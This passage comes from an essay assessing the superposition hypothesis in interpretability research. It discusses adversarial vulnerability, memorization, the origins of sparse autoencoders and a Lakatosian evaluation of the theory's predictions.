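Guo and colleagues left tests with SAEs on language models for later. They cite an April 2026 study by Sarkar and Deka in which small models, trained to imitate a larger one, stopped improving at a loss floor when their width was below a threshold of the same form. A further test would look for a bend in the loss curves of ordinary language models as they get narrower. If there is no bend at any width, either real features are much sparser than SAEs suggest or the toy model is wrong about the loss.

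### Why superposition makes a network easier to attack

Elhage and colleagues tested their toy models with adversarial examples, changing each input by a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

A short calculation shows why. Suppose n directions of length 1 are evenly spread over m dimensions. Ignoring the bias and the ReLU, the network's output for feature i is a weighted sum of all the inputs, with weights $W_i\cdot W_1,\dots,W_i\cdot W_n$. Without superposition, only the weight for feature i itself differs from zero. With superposition, an attacker can also make small changes to many other features, each of which pushes the output slightly in the same direction. The best attack of length δ changes the output by

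$$\delta\sqrt{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}=\delta\sqrt{\frac nm}$$

The squared error is therefore proportional to n/m, the number of features per dimension. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, it is five times what it would be without overlap. Once the toy model had superposition, we would expect it to be more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

The 2022 paper also listed facts about real networks that someone taking a "superposition maximalist stance" could claim to predict. Adversarial examples exist, they often work on networks other than the one they were designed for, and networks trained to resist them perform worse on ordinary inputs but are easier to interpret. According to the references in Gorton and Lewis's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), other researchers had published all of these findings by 2019, so they are at best use-novel. Elhage and colleagues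 noted that other compelling theories explain adversarial examples without superposition, and said they were hesitant to speculate about how much superposition contributes to them in practice.

### Does training against attacks reduce superposition?

One claim on the list, that making a network robust requires giving up some superposition, could still be tested. Elhage and colleagues had run a brief test in the toy model. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length.

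Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment more thoroughly with 100 features and 20 dimensions. At the same feature sparsity, networks trained on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs stored fewer features per dimension. These networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet18, an image classifier. SAEs reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately with the same number of active features, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but training against attacks could also make activations simpler in ways unrelated to overlap. A strong attack activated 2.8 times as many SAE features as clean images did in the last group of layers, but a weaker attack had almost no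 effect there.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different conclusion. They calculated each SAE feature's share $q_i$ of the total activity and defined the effective number of features as

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i\Big)$$

Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the weights.

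Adversarial training raised the effective number of features in some cases and lowered it in others. On simple image tasks, the number rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes but fell by up to 60% with ten. It tended to rise in wide networks and fall in narrow ones. In a ResNet-18 trained on small images, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deepest layers.

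This counts against the claim that robustness requires less superposition, but F also depends on how evenly the activity is spread across features. If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, F is about 2.6, although the network still represents four features. Some of the increases in F could therefore mean that training made the activity more even. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only for comparisons, not as a literal count. Together, the two studies give the general claim a likelihood ratio somewhat below 1, but a narrower version for networks that are short of space still looks plausible.

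### Attacks that transfer between networks

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues gave a more specific explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. They suggested that attacks would transfer if correlations between features strongly influence how a network arranges those features, because networks trained on similar data would then have similar interference.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested this on small classifiers that represented seven classes in two dimensions. They didn't need an SAE because they could read each class's direction from the final weight matrix. When the inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When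 a pattern of correlations linked all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred.

This is the best result in the literature on superposition and adversarial attacks, because the condition was written down three years earlier and the transfer rate could have stayed low even when the arrangements matched. But it is a toy result, and any theory in which similar networks make similar mistakes would also predict some increase in transfer.

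The same researchers also showed that attacks on their toy classifiers closely matched the direction the theory predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. But the main version of the classifier was linear, and the best attack on a linear network follows directly from its weights, so the agreement mostly confirms that the attack algorithm works.

Their experiments on vision transformers were less predictable. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions explained how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the true class and the target. On a ten-class task, the correlation was 0.89 when the network had only two dimensions before its final layer and 0.16 when it had ten. This is the expected trend, but part of it may come from the number of dimensions alone. A successful attack has to push the activations away from the true class and towards the target, and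 few directions do that in two dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. This claim is much weaker than the maximalist position and fits the evidence better.

### Predicting which questions a model will get wrong

If interference causes errors under attack, it might also cause some ordinary errors. In *Adversarial Concept Search* (June 2026), Lu, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which combinations of concepts a language model would fail on, without running the model on those combinations.

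For the question "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?", for example, they recorded the model's activations for two simpler questions, who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born. They subtracted the average activation for similar prompts from each, so that the question's format would not dominate, and measured the angle between the two resulting vectors. They expected more interference when the angle was smaller. They used only questions for which the model could answer both parts, so a wrong answer meant it had failed to combine them.

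Lu and colleagues' ranking worked for models from three families. When they grouped the questions by predicted interference, its correlation with accuracy was −0.855 for a small Llama model. In a second task, they predicted whether a model could recall a fact in another language by comparing its activations for the fact stated in English with the directions typical of that language. This beat the baseline in every case except Chinese on a Qwen model. They suggest that Qwen may store facts directly in Chinese because it was trained heavily on both English and Chinese, but they offered this explanation after seeing the failure.

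The method predicts, in the ordinary sense, answers the researchers hadn't yet looked at, and its predictions could easily have been no better than chance. The researchers did use a tenth of the examples to choose which layer to measure, which helped them a little.

The results are weaker evidence about superposition than about overlap. Two concepts can have similar representations in a model with more dimensions than features, and the model could confuse them there too. Even without interference, obscure facts might have less distinct representations and be harder to combine. The results are also in some tension with those from the word-count networks of Prieto and colleagues, where overlap between related words helped the network recover them. The theory therefore needs a rule for when overlap helps and when it hurts, because without one it could explain either outcome. For superposition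 in particular, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 seems reasonable.

### Storing examples instead of features

The 2022 toy model received new random data at every training step, so it could not memorize any of it. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (January 2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues instead trained it on a fixed set of T examples. Each example had 10,000 possible features, about ten of them active, and they scaled all examples to the same length. They gave most of their networks only two dimensions so they could plot the results.

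With few training examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the examples landed on the corners of a regular polygon, one at each corner. The network was treating each example as a feature. This makes sense under the theory, because two examples never occur at once, so they can't interfere with each other.

A ReLU can separate the corners because each one extends furthest in its own direction. With five corners, the nearest neighbors extend only 31% as far in that direction, since cos 72° is about 0.31. With 100 corners, they extend 99.8% as far, so the network needs much larger weights and a very precise threshold to tell them apart. With infinite precision, the network could memorize any number of perpendicular examples this way.

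With several thousand examples, the network switched to storing real features, arranging five of them in a pentagon and largely ignoring the other 9,995. At dataset sizes between these two solutions, its loss on new data rose before it fell again. This is double descent, a known effect in which more data or a larger model makes performance worse for a while before improving it.

Two outside researchers reproduced the general pattern. One of them, Adam Jermyn, found that the switch to real features came at about 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the original study. Neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference. Jermyn also tested two of their explanations for the timing. The first was that the switch came when the network ran out of room for examples. In that case, stronger weight decay should have made the switch come earlier, but it did not. The second was that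 the network needed several examples of each feature, so the timing should depend on how rare the features were. Jermyn's results supported this, with the switch coming when each feature had appeared roughly ten times, though the agreement was less neat in networks with more dimensions.

According to the paper, Chris Olah had predicted that roughly this setup would show the effect. But the prediction was private, and producing the effect required "careful tuning of hyperparameters". The tuning matters because adjusting an experiment until the expected pattern appears gives the prediction little chance to fail. Double descent was also known beforehand, so explaining it is an accommodation.

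There is little evidence from other networks. Olah looked for memorized examples in a small network trained to recognize handwritten digits. A few examples took up almost 100 times as much of a dimension as typical ones, and these tended to be odd-looking digits, but he called the result far from conclusive. Bereska and colleagues later trained a network on modular addition, and its effective number of features dropped sharply just as it began to solve new problems. This is consistent with the network moving from memorizing examples to using a general rule, but the result depends on their SAE-based measure of the number of features.

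In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues observed features in their one-layer language model that seemed to memorize particular phrases. This illustrates the idea but does not test it, because a phrase that recurs in the training text is a regular pattern, and a network could learn a feature for it the same way it learns one for Arabic script. To test the idea, researchers could insert chosen sentences into the training text once, ten times and a hundred times, and predict in advance which of them would get their own directions. Jermyn did something similar in the toy model. When one example appeared five times among 30,000, it replaced one of the five features in the pentagon.

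### Which result could most easily have gone the other way

The claim about adversarial examples was the riskiest. The idea that robust networks have less superposition was public in 2022, when nobody had tested it in real networks, and measurements in some networks do suggest the opposite. By contrast, the toy model's vulnerability was almost mathematically certain.

The loss-scaling exponent could have been far from 1, and a network without superposition should have had one near zero. But the researchers knew the Chinchilla exponent before they wrote their paper, and a mismatch might have led them to revise the toy model instead of abandoning the explanation.

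Of the three claims, the one about memorization had the least chance of failing, because the researchers tuned the experiment to produce the effect and have barely tested the idea outside toy models. The evidence still says little about whether the claim holds in real networks (the likelihood ratio is about 1).

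## Whether the theory led to the discoveries or named them

Researchers have relied heavily on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to test claims about superposition, and many of them credit the theory with leading them to train SAEs on language models. That credit can mean several things. A theory may entail a result, in which case the opposite result would count against it. It may motivate a method that people would otherwise not have tried. Or it may only supply words for whatever the method finds. To tell these apart, we need to know what people were doing before the theory existed and what they did differently afterwards.

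### Sparse coding before the toy model

Dictionary learning grew out of sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s to model how neurons in the brain might represent natural images. Templeton and colleagues point out that Olshausen and Field treated neurons as the sparse factors that explain an image, while interpretability researchers treat neurons as the data and features as the factors.

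By 2015, sparse coding had reached language research. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, turned word vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000 numbers, about 91% of them zero, by minimizing

$$\sum_i\Big(\|x_i-Da_i\|^2+\lambda\|a_i\|_1\Big)+\tau\|D\|^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a word's original vector, the columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and $a_i$ lists the word's strength in each direction. The part in brackets is the loss of a modern SAE, a reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, and the last term keeps the directions from growing. The main difference is that an SAE calculates the strengths with an encoder, while Faruqui and colleagues solved for each word's strengths directly.

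Faruqui and colleagues then showed three judges sets of five words. Four of the words ranked highest at the same position in the vector, and the judges had to pick the odd one out, such as "identity" in "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity". The judges were right 57% of the time with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones. The researchers also varied the length of the new vectors from one to 20 times the original, and performance on language tasks peaked at ten times.

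Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to word vectors a year later, and Bricken and colleagues cite a study by Subramanian and colleagues that did so with a sparse autoencoder. So dictionaries with more elements than the space has dimensions, the sparsity penalty and the sparse autoencoder all came before the toy model.

Yun and colleagues applied the method to a transformer in 2021 because they were dissatisfied with probes, which can find only properties that the researcher already has in mind. They trained one dictionary on all 12 layers of BERT, which took about two days on a single graphics card. From the activity of one direction alone, they could tell whether "left" was a verb with an F1 score of 96.5%, against 96.3% for a copy of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech. Another direction, which they called quite unexpected, responded to unit conversions such as "56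 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". They described each activation vector as a "sparse linear superposition" of basic elements.

It is unclear whether the dictionary Yun and colleagues built for BERT had more directions than BERT's 768 dimensions. They wrote that such dictionaries typically have more directions than dimensions, but Bricken and colleagues describe this one as undercomplete, meaning it had fewer. If Bricken and colleagues are right, the first transformer dictionary with more directions than dimensions came after the toy model.

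The theory of superposition did add a reason for making the dictionary large. Faruqui and colleagues had lengthened their vectors because researchers in image and signal processing had found long, sparse representations easier to separate and interpret. According to the theory, the network itself stores more features than it has dimensions, so a dictionary no larger than the layer must miss some. The theory also implies that the features are sparse, which gave researchers a reason to expect success.

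### From the toy model to the SAE

In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, search an ordinary model for a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, or combine the two. The aim of each was to list all of a model's features, which Elhage and colleagues hoped would make it possible to rule out certain kinds of harmful behavior.

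"Toy Models of Superposition" did not single out dictionary learning as the best way to deal with superposition. It warned that the dictionary for a large model might need a thousand times as many features as the model has neurons. Researchers would have to learn this dictionary from a table of activations with millions of columns (one per neuron) and billions of rows (one per token). The paper's open questions did not include whether dictionary learning would work. The one it considered most important in practice was how to control whether superposition occurs.

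Three months later, Conjecture's researchers (Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge) opened their report by saying that Anthropic's recent results had motivated them to look for a method that could identify features in superposition. They noted that many of the best-known methods for extracting features find no more directions than there are dimensions, which would be too few if the theory was right. This is good evidence that the theory motivated the work, because the three had not helped write the toy-model paper and had no reason to exaggerate its influence.

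Their SAE recovered known features from artificial data but gave unclear results on a language model. Sharkey later suspected that the team had trained it too briefly, and said a follow-up, *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, had addressed this. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* describes the follow-up as promising for extremely small models. It also mentions that Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's 2023 study, had repeated the experiment on artificial data.

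Cunningham and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, took their hypothesis from Elhage and colleagues and their method from Conjecture. They noted how similar the method was to that of Yun and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's team for concentrating on the sparse autoencoder, which Bricken's team had been exploring as one of several approaches. Templeton and colleagues later wrote that the toy models had "triggered" the efforts to apply dictionary learning.

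The theory's influence is well documented, but it is harder to say what would have happened without it. The toy model came eighteen months after the paper by Yun and colleagues, and Conjecture's report followed only three months later, which suggests that the theory sped things up. Sharkey estimated that Conjecture's report saved the field between 0.1 and four months. There is no similar estimate for the toy-model paper, and Yun and colleagues had already arrived at the method without it.

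Earlier work on sparse coding may also have helped to inspire the theory, which later led researchers back to sparse coding. Templeton and colleagues trace the modern idea of superposition to studies of embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Gabriel Goh. Goh also co-wrote the 2020 paper that named superposition in image classifiers, and gave detailed feedback on the toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues. The first version of the toy-model paper did not cite Arora's work, but Goh may have passed on some ideas from the older research. On the paper's current web page, Elhage and colleagues add that assuming something like superposition had already helped to find interpretable structure in some cases.

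### Which design choices came from the theory

The preference for SAEs over stronger algorithms came partly from the theory. The worry that a very strong algorithm might find features the model can't use fits a 2022 remark by Elhage and colleagues that compressed sensing algorithms are much more powerful than a layer of a network. Bricken and colleagues also gave practical reasons, including the amount of data an SAE can handle and the "significant issues with overfitting" in standard dictionary learning methods.

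Researchers made other choices by trial and error, sometimes against what a theorist would have expected. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, as the toy model does, because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as the direction that represents it. Sharing weights did no harm on the residual stream but sometimes made results worse on MLP layers. Bricken and colleagues, who studied an MLP layer, used separate weights for the encoder and decoder.

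Conjecture's researchers had to learn how to set the sparsity penalty from a mistake. They divided the penalty by the number of dictionary entries, so an active entry in a dictionary eight times larger was penalized only an eighth as much unless they raised the penalty's weight. They reported that larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, as if this were a fact about the problem. Sharkey later called the division "pretty silly" and said Logan Smith, one of Cunningham's co-authors, had probably noticed the error.

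Bricken and colleagues decided how much data to use by looking at the results. More data made features seem "sharper", so they eventually used 8 billion activation vectors. The theory suggests that rare features need a lot of data. A feature active on one token in ten million would appear about 800 times in 8 billion tokens but only ten times in 100 million. But no one could have calculated the right amount in advance without knowing how rare the features were.

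Trial and error led researchers away from an idea about dead entries, which never become active, that was based on artificial data. In Conjecture's tests, dead entries appeared when the dictionary was larger than the true number of features or the penalty was too high, so its researchers hoped to use them to find the right size for a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues instead treated them as a failure of training. They regularly reset each dead entry to match an activation vector that the SAE was reconstructing badly, which let a dictionary of the same size represent more features. A dead entry therefore doesn't show that the dictionary already covers all the model's features, because the entry may be dead as a result of poor training.

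The theory also gave Bricken and colleagues no way to tell whether an SAE had succeeded. They first hoped that the best dictionary would be the one that described the data with the least total information. This measure did not generally match their judgment of which features made sense, and SAEs with hundreds of features active at once could score better than sparser ones. They described themselves as "wandering in the dark" to some extent, and they ended up reading features by eye, watching how often each was active, and checking the reconstruction error.

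Artificial data with known features also helped, and the team called it crucial to their early progress. Using such data owes something to the toy-model paper, although researchers can test any sparse coding method on artificial data without believing that networks use superposition.

### Testing the vocabulary

A skeptic could accept all this and still suspect that the theory mainly contributed a vocabulary for describing whatever SAEs find. We can test this suspicion for a particular term by asking whether it led researchers to a new measurement or only labeled a result they already had.

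#### Interference weights

When Bricken and colleagues compared their Arabic script feature with the closest match in a second model, the two features' activity correlated at 0.91, but their effects on the scores of possible next tokens correlated at only 0.23. Both features raised the scores of Arabic tokens, while their small effects on thousands of other tokens looked like unrelated noise. Bricken and colleagues proposed that the model would do better if these small effects were zero, but that it can't eliminate them because its features share space. They called the unwanted effects interference weights.

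We can derive such weights from the theory. Suppose that each of N features should raise the score of its own token by 1 and leave the other N − 1 tokens alone. The ideal table of effects then has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the features act through m neurons, the real table can have a rank of at most m, and its squared errors must add up to at least

$$N-m$$

With 4,096 features and 512 neurons, that is 3,584, or seven eighths of the total squared weight in the ideal table. Real features share tokens, so the true figure should be lower, but some interference is unavoidable when features far outnumber neurons.

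The term refers to a consequence of the theory that the 2022 paper had not listed as a prediction. Bricken and colleagues later counted the observation among the reasons they had become more confident in superposition, but they also offered another explanation: a feature's effect on tokens that are already very unlikely may not matter. Even in a model without superposition, training would put little pressure on those weights to be exactly zero, so the observation is only slightly more likely with superposition than without it.

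The idea of interference weights did affect what the researchers measured. They needed a comparison that ignored effects with no practical consequence, so they multiplied each feature's activity by its weight for the token that actually came next. By this measure, features that were active together in the two models usually helped to predict the same tokens. Templeton and colleagues also chose to trace a feature's influence on particular outputs partly because they worried about interference weights. This term therefore passes the test, even though it began as a label for a puzzling result.

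#### Cross-layer superposition

Templeton and colleagues use the term "cross-layer superposition" for a feature that several layers compute together. Training puts little pressure on a model to confine a feature to one layer, so one layer might contribute 40% of its strength and the next layer 60%. An SAE trained on either layer's output would capture only part of the feature, while an SAE trained on the residual stream after both layers would capture all of it. They gave this as one of their reasons for studying the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their first listed reason was that the residual stream is smaller than an MLP layer and so takes less compute to work with.

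Others had made the same choice without the term. In 2021, Yun and colleagues trained a single dictionary across all layers because each block's output adds to everything before it. They also saw features develop gradually. Of the 200 contexts that most strongly activated the unit-conversion direction, none were unit conversions at layers 4 and 6, 64.5% were at layer 8, and 95.5% were at layer 10. We would expect this if several layers build a feature together, but it could also mean that later layers refine a cruder one.

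The term "cross-layer superposition" guided research in two ways. It made clear that an SAE in the middle of a model would miss the part of a feature that later layers supply, and it identified an obstacle to tools that try to reproduce what an MLP layer does to its input. But the name is misleading. A model with fewer features than dimensions could also spread each feature over several layers, so evidence for cross-layer superposition would not be evidence for superposition.

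#### Token-in-context features

A token-in-context feature responds to one token in one kind of text, such as "the" in writing about physics. Bricken and colleagues applied the term to features they had already observed, and they cited earlier reports of such features.

Researchers could not tell from the term alone what to do next. The useful question came from an older distinction in neuroscience between local and compositional codes. To represent four shapes in four colors, a local code uses one neuron for each of the 16 combinations, while a compositional code uses four neurons for shapes and four for colors.

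The number of features we count in text depends heavily on whether the code is local or compositional. With 100 tokens and 100 contexts, a local code needs 10,000 features, one for each combination, while a compositional code needs 200, one for each token and each context. A layer of 512 neurons has room for 200 perpendicular directions but not 10,000. If the SAE creates the combinations, an auditor who counts them would wrongly conclude that the layer uses superposition.

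Bricken and colleagues found that narrower features predict narrower vocabulary. A general feature for "the" in mathematical writing promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a more specific one for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier". But a compositional code could do the same by adding the effects of separate features for "the" and for machine learning, so the test is again whether a narrow feature does more than that sum. This test comes from the distinction between codes, while the term only names the problem.

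### What the researchers did not expect

Several authors have said that their results surprised them. Bricken and colleagues were surprised to find many features for "the" and to find that a small model distinguishes different kinds of base64. They were somewhat surprised that, with only 512 neurons, the model had features for a stock phrase from software licenses. Templeton and colleagues used a feature for inner conflict to make Claude admit that it had not really forgotten a word, and remarked that they might not have thought to look for such a feature.

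These surprises are evidence against the idea that researchers only found what the theory had led them to expect. They also show that the theory did not entail the findings, or its own authors would have expected them. Yun and colleagues were similarly surprised before the toy model existed, so the surprises probably came from dictionary learning, which doesn't require a list of features in advance.

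### Why a fruitful theory may still be false

The theory did motivate the search, and it deserves credit for that. But the fact that people tried a method because of a theory is not evidence that the theory is true. Let H be the hypothesis that language models use superposition, A the event that researchers try dictionary learning on them, and R the result that it finds interpretable features. The likelihood ratio for everything that happened is

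$$\frac{P(A,R\mid H)}{P(A,R\mid \text{not }H)}=\frac{P(A\mid H)}{P(A\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(R\mid A,H)}{P(R\mid A,\text{not }H)}$$

Researchers tried the method largely because they had read a persuasive paper about toy models. They could have read the same paper even if language models did not use superposition, so the first fraction on the right is close to 1. The support therefore has to come from the second fraction, which would be the same if they had tried the method on a whim.

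For interpretable features alone, the second fraction is not much above 1 either. Researchers who did not use the toy theory had already found interpretable directions with dictionary learning, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* reports similar scores for untrained networks. The paper therefore recommends routinely comparing results with those from randomized networks and measuring how abstract the features are. Results that superposition makes more likely, such as more recurring directions than dimensions, do support it, regardless of what inspired the experiment.

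False theories have often led to discoveries. Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on the efficiency of heat engines in 1824 while assuming that heat is a fluid that engines do not use up. Templeton and colleagues seem to distinguish a theory's usefulness from its truth when they describe features and superposition as "a pragmatically useful theory" and add that "it still isn't that tested".

Those who see fruitfulness as a sign of truth can reply that a false theory should lead researchers into dead ends more often than a true one. If a theory keeps leading to experiments that work, luck becomes a poor explanation, just as it does for Maher's coin guesser. This is sound in principle, but it depends on how often those experiments succeed. Anthropic's team tried all three approaches proposed in 2022. They abandoned the attempt to design models without superposition, and had trouble with standard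 dictionary learning before they succeeded with the SAE. One success in a few attempts, with a method that others had already used, gives the reply little support.

The Othello episode is a better example for their side. The theory gave Neel Nanda a reason to try another linear probe after the first had failed. It implied that some linear probe would succeed, so his success is evidence for the theory. But it supports only the claim that features are directions, because a model can represent a board of 64 squares linearly without having more features than dimensions.

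## Judging the program by Lakatos's criteria and using it to forecast

The discoveries that a theory inspires are poor evidence that it is true, so we have to judge superposition by how its claims fared. The table below gives results for the twenty dated claims and four others that became important in later tests. "Risk" means how easily a result could have contradicted the claim. "Mixed" covers claims that researchers confirmed only in part or only in toy models, and claims on which studies disagree.

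| Claim | Date | Kind | Risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic neurons exist | Sept. 2022 | Known fact | None | Used to build the theory |
| Clean and polysemantic neurons share layers | Sept. 2022 | Known fact | Low | Known but unused |
| Polysemantic neurons become more common with depth in InceptionV1 | Sept. 2022 | Known fact | Low | Known but unused, and the explanation is now in doubt |
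| Neurons in the first MLP layer are extremely polysemantic | Sept. 2022 | Known fact | Low | Fits only if its features are very rare |
| Superposition increases as features get rarer | Sept. 2022 | Forecast | Moderate | Untested in real networks |
| Real networks represent more features than dimensions | Sept. 2022 | Forecast | Moderate | Mixed: many directions recur, but some may be fragments |
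| Models make little use of nonlinear representations | Sept. 2022 | Forecast | Low | Mixed: a success on Othello, but features can be redefined |
| Mixture-of-experts models have less superposition | Sept. 2022 | Forecast | Moderate | Held up in direction |
| Designers can remove superposition, at a large cost | Sept. 2022 | Forecast | Low | Mixed: removed by construction, but neurons stayed polysemantic |
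| A small reduction in superposition costs almost nothing | Sept. 2022 | Forecast | Moderate | Untested |
| A dictionary may need to be a thousand times larger than the layer | Sept. 2022 | Forecast | Low | Untested |
| Any given feature gets its own neuron in a large enough model | Sept. 2022 | Forecast | Low | Untested |
| Superposition contributes to adversarial examples | Sept. 2022 | Hedged | Low | Mixed: clear in toy models only |
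| Robust networks have less superposition | Sept. 2022 | Hedged | High | Mixed: studies disagree |
| Attacks transfer when correlations fix the arrangement of features | Sept. 2022 | Hedged | Moderate | Mixed: confirmed in small classifiers only |
| Features form regular shapes | Sept. 2022 | Hedged | High | Failed in language models |
| Features that occur together are nearly perpendicular | Sept. 2022 | Hedged | Moderate | Failed, as far as SAE directions can be trusted |
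| Smooth loss curves consist of many small jumps | Sept. 2022 | Hedged | Moderate | Untested in language models |
| Whether superposition fades with scale | Sept. 2022 | Open question | None | No answer proposed |
| Features with similar effects have similar directions | Oct. 2023 | Revision | Moderate | Mixed: clusters confirmed, cause untested |
| Larger dictionaries split features towards an ideal set | Oct. 2023 | Revision | Low | Mixed: many learned features differ between SAEs |
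| Some features are continuous families | Oct. 2023 | Revision | Low | Held up |
| Sparse activations cannot make a language model fully monosemantic | Oct. 2023 | Revision | Moderate | Untested since |
| SAEs or similar methods will work on the largest models | Oct. 2023 | Forecast | Moderate | Held up in Claude 3 Sonnet |

Of the nine forecasts, two held up, three had mixed results and four are untested. Of the six hedged claims, three had mixed results, two failed and one is untested. Of the four revisions, one held up, two had mixed results and one is untested. The other five entries could not fail, because they are known facts and an open question.

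No outright forecast failed, but nearly half remain untested. Only two claims were high-risk. The one about regular shapes failed, and the evidence conflicts on the one about robust networks. The three claims that held up were low or moderate risk.

### How the date and the standard change the count

The results look better or worse depending on which claims we count as predictions. "Temporal" below means that nobody knew the result when the theorists made the claim, and "use-novel" also covers results that they knew but did not use in making it.

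| Standard and cut-off | Claims | Held up | Mixed | Failed | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal, December 2022 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Temporal, May 2024 | 16 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Use-novel, December 2022 | 16 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Use-novel, May 2024 | 18 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

Moving the cut-off to May 2024 adds the five claims of October 2023 and removes three that researchers had already tested by then, namely the two failed claims about geometry and the one about removing superposition. Someone defending the theory could therefore triple its successes and drop both failures just by choosing the later date. The earlier date is fairer for judging the theory of 2022, while the later date is more useful for judging how well researchers used what they had learned from small models.

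The choice of standard matters less. Use-novelty adds two known facts from the table (the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, and the trend with depth in InceptionV1). It also adds some results that were never on the list, such as Arora and colleagues' word senses and the loss exponent near 1. Of these, only the exponent changes the case for the theory much, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.

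### The hard core and the protective belt

No superposition researcher has published a list of claims they refuse to give up, so we have to infer the hard core from the claims they kept when results went badly. When a linear probe failed on Othello, Olah and Nanda questioned the choice of features and kept the idea that features are directions. When SAEs left part of Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained, Templeton and colleagues suggested that the model might have many more features. The hard core therefore seems to be that features are directions and that models hold more of them than they have dimensions.

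Researchers were willing to change the assumptions that features are independent, one-dimensional and evenly spaced, and that squared error is a good enough substitute for a language model's loss. These assumptions therefore belong to the protective belt. One-dimensionality is a borderline case, because a curve is not a single direction. Keeping it in the belt means loosening the core claim to allow features to be low-dimensional regions as well as directions. A strict follower of Lakatos could say that the core changed in 2023.

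| Problem | Revision | New consequence | Result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions were not evenly spaced | Related features have similar directions | Other models have clusters too | Found in Claude 3 Sonnet | Progressive |
| Real features are correlated | Correlations in the text shape the arrangement | Clusters weaken in wider layers | Shown in word-count networks only | Ad hoc₂ |
| Features kept splitting | Some features are curves | Groups of SAE directions tile a curve | Found in Llama 3.1 8B | Progressive |
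| A linear probe failed on Othello | The model tracks "mine" and "theirs" | A different linear probe works | It did | Progressive |
| Neurons stayed polysemantic without superposition | Cross-entropy rewards shared neurons | Squared error should not | Untested | Ad hoc₂ |
| SAEs left variance unexplained | Many features are too rare to find | A billion live features reach concepts that appear once in a billion tokens | Untested | Ad hoc₂ |

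The clusters are a good reason to call the program progressive, because the revised claim held in a much larger model that wasn't used to revise it. But a skeptic can reply that SAEs may create such clusters in any model. Even if we accept the clusters, the explanation that features cluster because they have similar effects remains ad hoc₂.

Elhage and colleagues announced a plan to start from regular shapes and then allow for uneven features, much as Newton moved from one planet to several. Prieto and colleagues' work on correlations follows that plan. The predictions about width and weight decay could make this revision progressive, but nobody has confirmed them in a language model.

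The case of curves is harder to classify. The suggestion that some features are curves came more than two years before Goodfire found SAE directions tiling them, which favors calling the hypothesis progressive. A hostile reader could call it ad hoc₃, meaning a true hypothesis attached to a program that doesn't need it, since other theories predict curves without any shortage of dimensions. The 2022 paper weakens this objection by referring to an appendix on multidimensional features, which its authors were evidently already considering.

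The Othello revision counts as progressive because Nanda did not stop at proposing different features but went on to name them and find them.

The revision about the loss function harmed the program most. It protected the core, but only by allowing for causes of polysemantic neurons other than superposition, which made these neurons weaker evidence for the theory meant to explain them. However, the calculation behind the revision is exact, and it implies that networks trained on squared error should not have the same tendency to share neurons. This prediction is new, and researchers could test it with little effort.

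The idea that many features are too rare to find includes a specific number, which keeps it from being ad hoc₁. But without the billion-feature experiment, defenders of the idea can explain any amount of unexplained variance by supposing that more features remain undiscovered.

Three of the six revisions led to new findings, which satisfies Lakatos's requirement that a program's predictions succeed now and then. All three findings concern features as directions or how those directions are arranged, so the program has been progressive on that half of its core. It has made little progress on the other half, the claim that features outnumber dimensions, which none of the three findings confirms.

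### The neuron program as a rival

By Lakatos's standards, the best reason to abandon a program is a better rival. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata proposed a possible rival in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had co-written the 2020 paper that introduced superposition, and now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1.

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new network, which had the same training data and model size. Elhage and colleagues had attributed the hard-to-interpret neurons in late layers to rare features, but those features were no more common in the new network's training data. A defender of the theory could say that the better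 architecture spread the features over more layers, but the theory had not predicted this.

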